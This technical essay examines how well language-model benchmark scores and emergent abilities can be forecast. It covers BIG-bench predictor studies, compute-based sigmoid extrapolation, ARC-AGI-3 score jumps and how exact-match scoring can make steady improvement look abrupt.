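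But the groups may not be equally spread out, and R² divides each group's squared error by that group's own variance. Suppose the typical error is exactly 0.05 in both. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in one group and 0.20 in the other, R² is

$$1 - \frac{0.05^2}{0.25^2} = 0.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{0.05^2}{0.20^2} = 0.94$$

So two equally accurate sets of predictions can differ by 0.02, which is twice the gap in the study.

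One can work out what the published figures imply about the errors. Let $s_e$ be the standard deviation of scores on emergent tasks and $s_o$ the standard deviation on the others. Then

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_e}{\text{RMSE}_o} = \frac{s_e}{s_o}\sqrt{\frac{1-0.94}{1-0.95}} \approx 1.10 \times \frac{s_e}{s_o}$$

If scores on emergent tasks are 9% less spread out than scores on the others, the errors are equal and the 0.01 gap in R² comes entirely from the difference in spread. If they are 25% more spread out, errors on emergent tasks are 37% larger, and most of that difference doesn't show up in the gap. More spread seems plausible for tasks on which scores jump, but a group's spread also depends on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. The R² values alone don't show whether emergent tasks had larger errors.

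The paper gives no uncertainty for the gap between 0.94 and 0.95. Because both figures are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. An unlucky split is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since the network's R² for all tasks together varied by only about 0.0014 (one standard deviation) between the ten random test sets. The mix of tasks in each group is a more serious source of uncertainty. If a group has the overall spread of 0.225, raising the typical error from 0.05 to 0.09 on a tenth of its records would lower its R² from 0.95 to 0.94. A few unusual tasks could do that, and a different benchmark would have different unusual tasks.

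The labels add to this problem. They apply to whole tasks, while the records are for subtasks, and some tasks have far more subtasks than others. More than 40 of the 313 subtasks come from a single task, natural_instructions, so one label classifies at least an eighth of the subtasks. The records also include at least 15 arithmetic subtasks. Arithmetic is missing from Wei and colleagues' lists of emergent tasks, so anyone who follows the lists literally will count these subtasks as non-emergent.

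The code and processed records are public, in a repository called *predicting big bench*, so anyone can check the comparison. A useful check would report RMSE for both groups, then resample whole tasks many times to see how often the emergent group still has the higher error. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that the two groups were about equally predictable in this setting, and that we don't know which was harder to predict.

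### Why modified arithmetic was so predictable

The five subtasks with the highest R² came from qa_wikidata, linguistic_mappings and modified arithmetic. Scores on the first two improve steadily with scale, so their high R² is unsurprising, but modified arithmetic is emergent.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor learned the jump from similar experiments. The random split almost always makes this possible. Suppose the test set contains a large model's score on modified arithmetic with two worked examples. The same model's scores with 0, 1, 3 and 5 examples are separate records, each with about an 80% chance of being in the training set. If all four records exist, the chance that none is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

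Other records also help with prediction. The task has several closely related subtasks, such as two_digit_multiplication_plus_one and two_digit_multiplication_control, and a model that can do one may well be able to do another. The three BIG-G families are also similar, so a jump in one is good evidence of a jump in another.

For the same typical error, R² is higher on a task like this, where some models fail completely and others do well, because the scores are widely spread. If the typical error is 0.05, R² is 0.97 when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and 0 when their standard deviation is 0.05. Such a task can therefore reach the top of the ranking without unusually small errors. Ye and colleagues examined by hand the scaling curves of tasks at the bottom of the ranking and found them hard to explain. They left open what these tasks have in common.

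### Harder splits

The researchers then made the test progressively harder by withholding whole blocks of related records. In one version, they removed all of a model's scores on a task, regardless of the number of worked examples. In another, they kept the number of examples fixed and removed the scores of every model size in a family on a task. In a third, they combined the two, so the predictor had no results for a given family on a given task.

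In the hardest version, they divided the families and the tasks into three groups each, then withheld every result for one group of families on one group of tasks. This imitates the situation of a developer who has tested a new family on two thirds of the tasks and wants to estimate its scores on the rest. The predictor still has the new family's scores on the other tasks and other families' scores on the withheld tasks.

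| Withheld together | Network RMSE | Network R² | Trees R² | Network correlation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single records | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All numbers of examples for a model on a task | 0.062 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| All sizes for a family on a task, at one number of examples | 0.056 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Everything for a family on a task | 0.074 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
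| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.084 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The third row supports the explanation of modified arithmetic. The network can reconstruct a family's scores at every size quite accurately if it has that family's scores on the same task with a different number of examples. Much of its success in predicting scaling curves therefore comes from copying a curve already in the records.

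Accuracy fell more when the family's results on the task were missing altogether, but R² was still 0.86, so the predictor can learn something useful about a family's performance on one task from its performance on others. Gradient-boosted trees lost more accuracy than the neural network, although the two had been equal on the random split. The correlation within tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.62, a larger drop than in R², which suggests that the network was relying more on which tasks are easy.

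These results cover emergent and other tasks together, so they don't show whether the gap between them grows as the split gets harder. It probably does, because the random split leaves most jumps in the training data and the harder splits remove many of them. The harder splits may also be easier than they seem for the three BIG-G families, because if the researchers withheld two families at a time, at least one of the three always stayed in the training data.

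When the predictor had none of a model family's results on a task, its best predictions were again for tasks and families that closely resembled others. The tasks were typically subtasks of modified arithmetic, linguistic_mappings or bbq_lite, a test of social bias, and the families were usually BIG-G. So an emergent task can be predictable even without any of a family's results on it, provided that a similar family has improved sharply on the task or the same family has done so on a similar subtask.

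### False predictions of emergence

The worst predictions included several that Ye and colleagues describe as false positives of emergence, where the network predicted a jump but the model family's actual scores stayed low. Learning from other families carries this risk. A jump in one family is evidence of a jump in another, but families differ in their training data and architecture, and sometimes the second family doesn't jump at any size tested.

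The researchers concluded that overestimation was a common mistake, but noted that they had found these cases by looking for the lowest R², which tends to select overestimates. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose four models of increasing size score 0, 0, 0 and 0.04, and the predictor forecasts 0, 0, 0 and 0.60. R² is about −260, because the actual scores hardly vary. If the forecast and actual scores are swapped, so that the predictor misses a real jump to 0.60, the error is the same size but R² is −0.16.

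A list of the lowest R² values will therefore be full of false alarms even if missed jumps are just as common. The paper doesn't count either kind of mistake, so it's unclear whether the predictor tends to predict too much emergence or too little. For someone worried about a dangerous ability, the two mistakes have very different consequences, and a useful forecast would need to report them separately.

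### Predicting larger models

All the splits so far leave models of every size in the training data. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues tested extrapolation by withholding all results for the largest GPT-3 model (listed as 200B, though its developers give 175 billion parameters) and, in a separate experiment, all results for the largest PaLM model (listed as 535B, though its developers give 540 billion). For comparison, they also trained on results with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples and predicted results with 3.

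The researchers ran each experiment under three conditions. In the strict one, the predictor had no access to the test results. In the second, they used 10% of the test results to choose the predictor's settings and decide when to stop training, but not to train it. In the third, they added that 10% to the training data. The table gives R² on the other 90% of the test results.

| What the predictor had to forecast | No test results | 10% used to choose settings | 10% used for training |
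|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Largest PaLM | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Predicting results with three worked examples was easy because every model had already attempted the tasks with fewer. Predicting how a larger model would perform was much harder. For the largest PaLM, the RMSE was 0.27, more than five times the error on the random split. Guessing PaLM's average score for every task would have given an RMSE of about 0.29, so the predictor was barely better.

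When the researchers withheld the largest GPT-3, the predictor could still learn what models of that size tend to do from two larger models, Gopher (280 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion). Forecasting PaLM 540B is extrapolation in the strict sense, because it is the largest model in the dataset, and the predictor had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from. The step up in size doesn't explain why the result was worse for PaLM, because the step was smaller for PaLM (about 9 times, from 62 billion) than for GPT-3 (about 13 times, from 13 billion).

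Emergence probably contributed to the poor result. Wei and colleagues list 28 tasks on which only the largest PaLM showed the ability, and for any of these that remained after filtering, the training data contained no jump to learn from. Ye and colleagues also connect the result to the difficulty of predicting emergent abilities. But they report one figure for all tasks, so the experiment doesn't compare emergent tasks with others. If emergent tasks made up a third of the records and accounted for all of the error, their RMSE would be 0.47, which is very high even for missed jumps, so the predictor probably made sizeable errors on many ordinary tasks too.

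Using 10% of the test results only to choose the predictor's settings cut its error on PaLM from 0.27 to 0.19. Training on them cut it further, to 0.17. The researchers take the larger gain, from choosing settings, as a sign of overfitting. In the strict condition, they chose the settings that worked best on familiar models, and these settings captured details of those models that didn't carry over to a new one. A small sample of the new model's scores was enough to choose better settings.

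Someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet has no such sample. The conditions with 10% of the results correspond to forecasting a model that the developer has already trained and begun testing. Those results are a random sample of records, so if a model has results for all five numbers of worked examples, about a third of its test records will have another record from the same subtask in the sample. A forecaster can therefore see directly from the sample that the new model has made some of the jumps.

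Because a few results from a new model help so much, Ye and colleagues looked for the best tasks to test it on first. They used "small-bench" to mean the set of tasks from which one can best estimate a new family's scores on the rest of BIG-bench. They searched for sets of 4 to 42 tasks with several methods, and trying 5,000 random sets worked about as well as the more elaborate ones. One set they found was as informative as BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of 24 difficult tasks, with only a third as many tasks. BIG-bench Hard did poorly for its size because medium-sized models score near zero on it, and such scores are little help in predicting performance on other tasks. In one comparison, estimates based on BIG-bench Hard ranked a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model above a GPT-3 model, while estimates based on a small-bench of equal size correctly put GPT-3 ahead. Ye and colleagues also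 got competitive sets by grouping tasks that the neural network had learned to treat alike and choosing one from the centre of each group, so a varied set seems to work better than a uniformly hard one.

### The study's limits and how a survey reports it

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their study focuses on interpolation and covers only a fraction of the language models that existed, and that six families are too few for some of the experiments, especially those that withhold whole families. The predictors' inputs also leave out the content of the tasks and how the models were built, both of which could improve the predictions. All six families date from 2020 to 2022, so the study provides no evidence about later models trained with different methods.

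Berti and colleagues later cited the finding in a part of their survey about forecasting abilities that appear suddenly with scale. They report the R² above 95%, add that predictions get worse for unseen combinations of families and tasks, and write that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable". They don't mention that the gap was only 0.01, or that R² fell to 0.15 for the largest PaLM. The study measured that gap under a split that left most of the jumps in the training data, and it never tested emergent tasks separately on a larger model. A reader of the survey could easily but wrongly conclude that the study found a substantial difference between the two kinds of ability and had some success in forecasting emergence in larger models.

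## Extrapolating benchmark scores from less compute to more

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs a forecast for a model beyond the range of the data, which is where Ye and colleagues' predictors failed. David Owen tested a method designed for such forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Average scores over many tasks were moderately predictable from training compute, and scores on single tasks were less so. The method also needed models that had already made some progress.

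### From compute to loss to score

Owen collected BIG-bench and MMLU results for 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, with training compute that varied by a factor of 100,000. He first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its numbers of parameters and training tokens. This puts models from different companies on one axis even if nobody has published their losses. But two models with the same numbers of parameters and tokens get the same estimate, even if one learned from much better text.

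He also expressed each loss as "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and text. This corrects for models that are too large for the amount of text they were trained on, such as GPT-3. With the constants DeepMind published for the loss formula in 2022, the estimated loss is 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, even though that PaLM used slightly less compute. This small difference may partly explain why the smaller PaLM could do 14 BIG-bench tasks that GPT-3 couldn't.

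Owen then fitted a curve from loss to benchmark score, usually a sigmoid, which is S-shaped. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an earlier forecast, had combined a loss formula with sigmoids in much the same way. In its simplest form the curve is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions the model gets right, $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $m$ is the midpoint at which the score reaches 50%, and $k$ is the slope. Owen preferred curves with few parameters because he had only tens of data points for each task.

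To test the method, he fitted the curve without the models at its high end, then compared its predictions with those models' actual scores. On aggregate benchmarks (MMLU and BIG-bench Hard), forecasts across one order of magnitude of compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually over larger gaps. On individual BIG-bench tasks, more than half of the forecasts had an error below 10%, but some were far worse, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts still clearly beat chance and a baseline that guessed each task's average score.

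The single-task result covers tasks of every kind and gives no separate error for emergent tasks, which probably account for much of the long tail. According to Owen, earlier studies were more pessimistic because they looked at only a few models, and some curves that look erratic with four or five points look fairly regular with thirty.

The method can do better when the models have more in common. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to 17 separate tasks, converted each loss into an accuracy with a sigmoid, and used the average to estimate CORE, a score over 22 tasks. For a model left out of every fit, it predicted 0.384, and the observed score was 0.387. The error is very small, but it is for one model and an average, in which errors on single tasks can cancel out. Forecasts made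 from a predicted loss also depend on that prediction being right. Lourie and colleagues write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such forecasts "inherit and compound" the loss forecast's tuning difficulties.

### Why scores must already be rising

Owen's condition that some progress must be visible follows from the shape of the curve. Suppose a test has 200 questions that nobody can get right by guessing, and a forecaster wants to know whether the curve's midpoint is at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOPs. The table shows the expected results for a steep curve (slope 3) and a shallow one (slope 0.6).

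| Slope | Midpoint (FLOPs) | Right answers at 10²² | Right answers at 10²³ | Score at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 10²⁴ | 46 | 71 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 10²⁵ | 28 | 46 | 35% |

If the curve is steep, a model trained with 10²² FLOPs has a 61% chance of getting every question wrong if the midpoint is the nearer one, and a 98% chance if it is the farther one. A zero is therefore weak evidence about which midpoint is right, even though the two curves are 45 points apart at 10²⁴ FLOPs. Testing smaller models doesn't help, because they score even closer to zero. A longer test helps, but even with the nearer midpoint, it would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of at least one right answer.

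If the curve is shallow, the same model gets about 46 questions right with the nearer midpoint and about 28 with the farther. Chance typically changes these counts by only 5 or 6, so the forecaster can usually tell which midpoint is correct. If the curve is steep, the forecaster can't do this until 10²³ FLOPs, only one order of magnitude below the ability's midpoint. The model then gets nine or ten questions right with the nearer midpoint and probably none or one with the farther.

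The example makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the slope. In practice the forecaster must estimate both the slope and the midpoint from the same few scores. Suppose a model with 0.5 billion parameters gets 1 of 600 answers right, and a model with 1.5 billion gets 3 of 600 right. A sigmoid through those two points predicts a score of 10% for a model with 32 billion parameters. If the second model had got 6 answers right instead of 3, the prediction would be 60%.

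Errors of this size occur with real models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the scores of Alibaba's two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

The same paper reports an error in the opposite direction for Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs answered between 0.5% and 2% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the one trained with 10²³ FLOPs scored 25.9%. A curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs underpredicted that score by 13 points. Adding the models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points, twice Owen's average error when extrapolating a similar distance.

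When small models' scores are flat, they barely constrain the fitted curve, so its predictions can be too high or too low. These cases aren't typical of all benchmarks, though. For their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues chose pairs of model family and test in which some models scored zero and others didn't, because those were the informative ones. The standard fit had a median error of 21 points on these pairs. They cut it to 4.3 by giving the small models hints, which is one of several ways to find a signal in the flat region.

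### Why averages are easier to forecast

An average over many tasks can rise steadily even if the score on every task jumps, just as a smooth loss curve can be made up of abrupt improvements. Suppose a benchmark has many tasks, each with the steep slope of 3, and their midpoints are spread evenly between 10²¹ and 10²⁷ FLOPs. The average score is 17% at 10²² FLOPs, 33% at 10²³, 50% at 10²⁴ and 67% at 10²⁵. Someone with models only up to 10²³ FLOPs could correctly predict the scores at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ by extending a straight line.

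The same forecaster would not know which tasks were about to jump. About a sixth of them jump with each tenfold increase in compute, and a task still scores only 0.2% at a hundredth of the compute needed to reach its midpoint. Owen sees the predictability of aggregate scores as support for the idea that high-level capabilities are predictable with scale. That seems reasonable for a model's general level, but it's little help to someone who needs to know about one ability, such as whether the next model can write working malware.

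Averaging across tasks also cancels out noise. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured this for AI agents that improve over hours of work in one environment, not for models trained with more compute. Single tasks had noisy and idiosyncratic curves, but as the researchers averaged more of them, from 1 up to all 134, the error of a fitted S-curve fell at every step. With all 134, the curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation for each of five models, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted the scores up to hour 12.

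Extrapolating a benchmark's average score doesn't work if all the tasks improve suddenly at the same point. If every task depends on the same missing skill, the average will stay flat and then rise steeply, just as a single task's score does.

### What became of the BIG-bench projection

Owen also forecast that, if trends continued, BIG-bench scores would pass 80%, which he took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of scaled compute. He put the chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at about 90%. The largest PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

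The forecast had a real success on BIG-bench Hard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the benchmark consists of 23 tasks (24 in Ye and colleagues' count) on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the tasks were selected. By February 2025, the best models scored above 90% on it, and developers were leaving it out of their reports (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*).

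It is much harder to check whether scores crossed 80% near the predicted amount of compute. Kazemi and colleagues give scores without training compute, and companies have published little about the compute behind recent closed models, as someone noted in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Developers had also begun to train models to reason at length before answering. If that raised scores without much extra pretraining compute, models could have passed 80% with less compute than the curve implied, or for reasons it didn't account for.

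High scores on this benchmark may also overstate a model's ability. Kazemi and colleagues note that 8 of the 23 tasks offer only two answers, so random guesses are often right, and that some questions have shortcuts. For example, in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. They replaced each task with a harder one that tests similar skills. On the new tasks, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%.

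Those figures look low partly because of how the researchers made the test. They kept increasing the difficulty until two reference models scored below 70% on every task, and they reported a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the worst results. (The harmonic mean of 90% and 10% is 18%, while the ordinary mean is 50%.) Even so, no one could have used a correct forecast for BIG-bench Hard to tell how the same models would do on harder questions of the same kind.

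### A steady index and a steep benchmark, 2024–2026

Compute figures for new models are scarce, so people now usually plot progress against release dates. Progress over time reflects better data and new training methods as well as more compute, so these plots can't test Owen's method directly. They still show the same contrast between averages and single benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and a sigmoid links them to the score:

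$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the curve from Owen's method with capability in place of compute. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, yet the capability of the best models rises nearly linearly over time.

Even a broad average can change pace. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Someone who extended the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a gain of about 16 points, compared with about 30 at the later rate.

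Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a quite different pattern. The benchmark is a set of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve all of them. The table lists some models' scores alongside their values on Epoch's index.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index (90% interval) | ARC-AGI-3 |
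|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.5 (155–158) | 0.26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 (156–161) | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 (156–160) | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 (159–164) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 (159–165) | 30.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to Opus 5, the index rose by 3 points, which is within its margin of error, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose seventyfold. In April, a forecaster with only the ARC-AGI-3 scores could not have found the midpoint of the curve, because several models scored below 1%, as with the steep curves above. The index didn't help much either, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost level on it but their ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by a factor of four. Ho and colleagues had noticed a related problem in their own fit, which probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most scores on them lie on the flat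 part of the sigmoid.

Some of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, a pattern that would look abrupt under almost any scoring rule.

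Targeted training may also have contributed to the jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games. If targeted training caused much of the jump, a curve of scores against compute couldn't have predicted it.

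The test harness, the software that connects a model to the games, makes an even larger difference. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very steep for two months.

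Even with the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. All those results come from the same trained model, so there is no single score to plot against its training compute.

One rough forecast for ARC-AGI-3 came true. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if one extended the line on the chart, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five models above 97%, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although Astra's figure matches the adapter result and the table doesn't give the harness for the others. Alberto made the forecast after scores had begun to rise. Three months earlier, the best score he mentions was 0.43%, and a line drawn then would have been nearly level.

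## Arithmetic scored by exact match

A language model's arithmetic is usually scored by exact match, which gives an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right therefore scores no better than one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scoring rules like this had produced many of the jumps that others called emergent. They showed that steady improvement can look abrupt under exact match, but they did not show that anyone could have forecast the exact-match score.

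### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$. In terms of the loss, $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, so if the loss on these tokens falls smoothly with scale, $p$ rises smoothly. Now let the answer have $L$ tokens, and assume that a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Then

$$P(\text{exact match}) \approx p^L \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

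The first formula multiplies $L$ probabilities together, because every token has to be right. The second adds up $L$ chances of a mistake. For an answer of five tokens they give:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of one wrong token from each five-token answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase raises exact match by 14 percentage points and the second by 42. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

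With $p = 0.3$, a model gets about one in 410 five-token answers right, so it will probably score zero on a short test.

Raising $p$ to a power isn't enough to account for GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, though, from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Under the formula, exact match equals $e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$, so the two scores reveal how much the loss on the answer tokens changed, whatever the length of the answer:

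$$\frac{\ln 0.08}{\ln 0.80} \approx 11$$

The loss on the answer tokens must have fallen to about an eleventh of its earlier value. Kaplan and colleagues' power law implies that the overall loss fell by only about 18% over the same increase in model size. If the loss on the answer tokens had also fallen by 18%, exact match would have risen from 8% to 13%.

This estimate is rough, because errors on different digits aren't independent. It is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which assumes that the loss on the answers falls smoothly but not that it falls slowly. But it means that the scoring rule amplified an improvement that was already fast. A forecaster would have needed to know how quickly the loss on arithmetic was falling, and the scaling law for general text doesn't provide that.

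### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped on both tasks when the answer had four or five digits.

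The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Performance now improved gradually with model size. Errors also increased roughly in proportion to the answer's length, as $L(1-p)$ implies.

In another test, they kept exact match but enlarged the test set. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, including the small ones that had appeared unable to do them. Accuracy fell approximately geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. So the small models already had some of the ability, but the original tests had too few questions to detect it.

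This is good evidence that exact match hid real progress, but weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Almost any rising sequence of four points looks fairly smooth, and the data would not show a sudden improvement between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues point out that the paper says its formula matches the results "qualitatively" and gives no error bounds or statistical tests. They also see irregularities in some of the edit-distance curves.

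Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the enlarged test's results with accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1% to 10% looks as large as the step from 10% to 100%. They note that accuracy on longer answers still went from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and ask why that shouldn't count as a jump. The two groups are partly talking about different things. A larger test shows that small models can sometimes do the task, but it doesn't make the rise in accuracy any less steep.

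Edit distance is also a flawed measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and Berti and colleagues observe that the answer 2724 is only one digit replacement away from the correct one, although it is off by 7,000. A model could improve its edit distance by producing numbers that look more like the answer without getting much better at adding.

### The BIG-bench survey and the vision experiments

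If scoring rules cause the jumps, the jumps should be concentrated under particular rules, whatever the model or task. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in BIG-bench, where task designers had used 39 preferred metrics. At most 5 of the 39 showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness formula, and 4 did by Wei and colleagues' hand labels. Two of those 4, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

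How much the 92% shows depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two rules, exact match and multiple choice. If most scores in the benchmark come from them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the rules played no part in producing emergence. In Ye and colleagues' BIG-bench records, 93% used exact match, multiple choice or ROUGE, but those records are a different sample, and ROUGE accounts for an unknown part of the 93%.

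The count of 5 metrics also depends on a cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's group counted a result as emergent only if its breakthroughness was above 100. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. On a metric that runs from 0 to 1, the overall improvement can't exceed 1, so a score above 100 requires a median step between neighbouring models of less than 0.01. A model family that jumps from failure to success but fluctuates by 0.02 in its flat region would miss the cutoff.

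Comparing two metrics on the same task avoids the problem of unequal use. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA's multiple-choice results, and the jumps disappeared under a continuous metric. But Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test and note that one of them, a set of Swahili proverbs, didn't look emergent under the original metric either.

The survey also led Schaeffer and colleagues to warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will look emergent through noise alone. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

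In their last experiments, they instead took image models, for which they knew of no reports of emergence, and chose metrics that would make a jump appear. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the compressed layer got larger, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. But for some fixed cutoffs, the share of images with an error below the cutoff stayed near zero and then shot up. This happens when many images have similar errors, because these all fall below the cutoff at around the same network size.

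The same thing happened with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but when the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole group of characters correctly, the curve looked much like the published examples of emergence. They repeated this with an older type of network and handwritten digits. In a 2024 interview with AIhub, Brando Miranda, who answered for Schaeffer and colleagues, described the work on images as an intervention in which they changed only the metric and saw the jump appear. The experiments show that a scoring rule can be enough to create a jump, but they can't show that it caused the jump in any particular language model, where the loss on the task may also have fallen abruptly.

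### Forecasting the score that users care about

A developer who wants to know whether the next model will add correctly could measure how often small models get single tokens right, extend that trend to the larger model, and convert the result into an exact-match score. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test such a forecast. They rescored existing models, including the one whose score had jumped. Their result therefore supports the claim that some jumps come from the scoring rule, but it doesn't show how accurately one could have predicted the 175-billion-parameter model's exact-match score from the three smaller models.

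The final conversion, from edit distance to exact match, can go wrong even if the forecast of edit distance is perfect. Suppose a model makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per five-token answer, all of them replacements. If no answer contains more than one mistake, half the answers are wrong and exact match is 50%. If mistakes always occur together, so that a tenth of the answers have every token wrong and the rest are perfect, exact match is 90%. The independence assumption gives 59%. Edit distance is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how the mistakes cluster to predict exact match. The clustering might change with scale, for example if larger models learn a general procedure for carrying digits.

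Small errors in the forecast of $p$ also become large errors in exact match when answers are long. For a 100-token answer, $p = 0.99$ gives an exact match of 37% and $p = 0.98$ gives 13%, so a one-point error in per-token accuracy produces an error of about 23 points in exact match. Exact match is therefore harder to forecast than the smooth measure is to extrapolate, and it gets harder to forecast as answers get longer.

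On at least one emergent task, a good forecast of the smooth measure would have been little help in predicting exact match. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored BIG-bench's word-unscrambling task by both exact match and edit distance. Exact match was flat and then rose, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, and the two were only weakly correlated. Wu and Lo also tried a measure based on how similar the answer and the target are in meaning. It separated easy questions from hard ones better, but they judged that converting it back to exact match would be too noisy to be useful.

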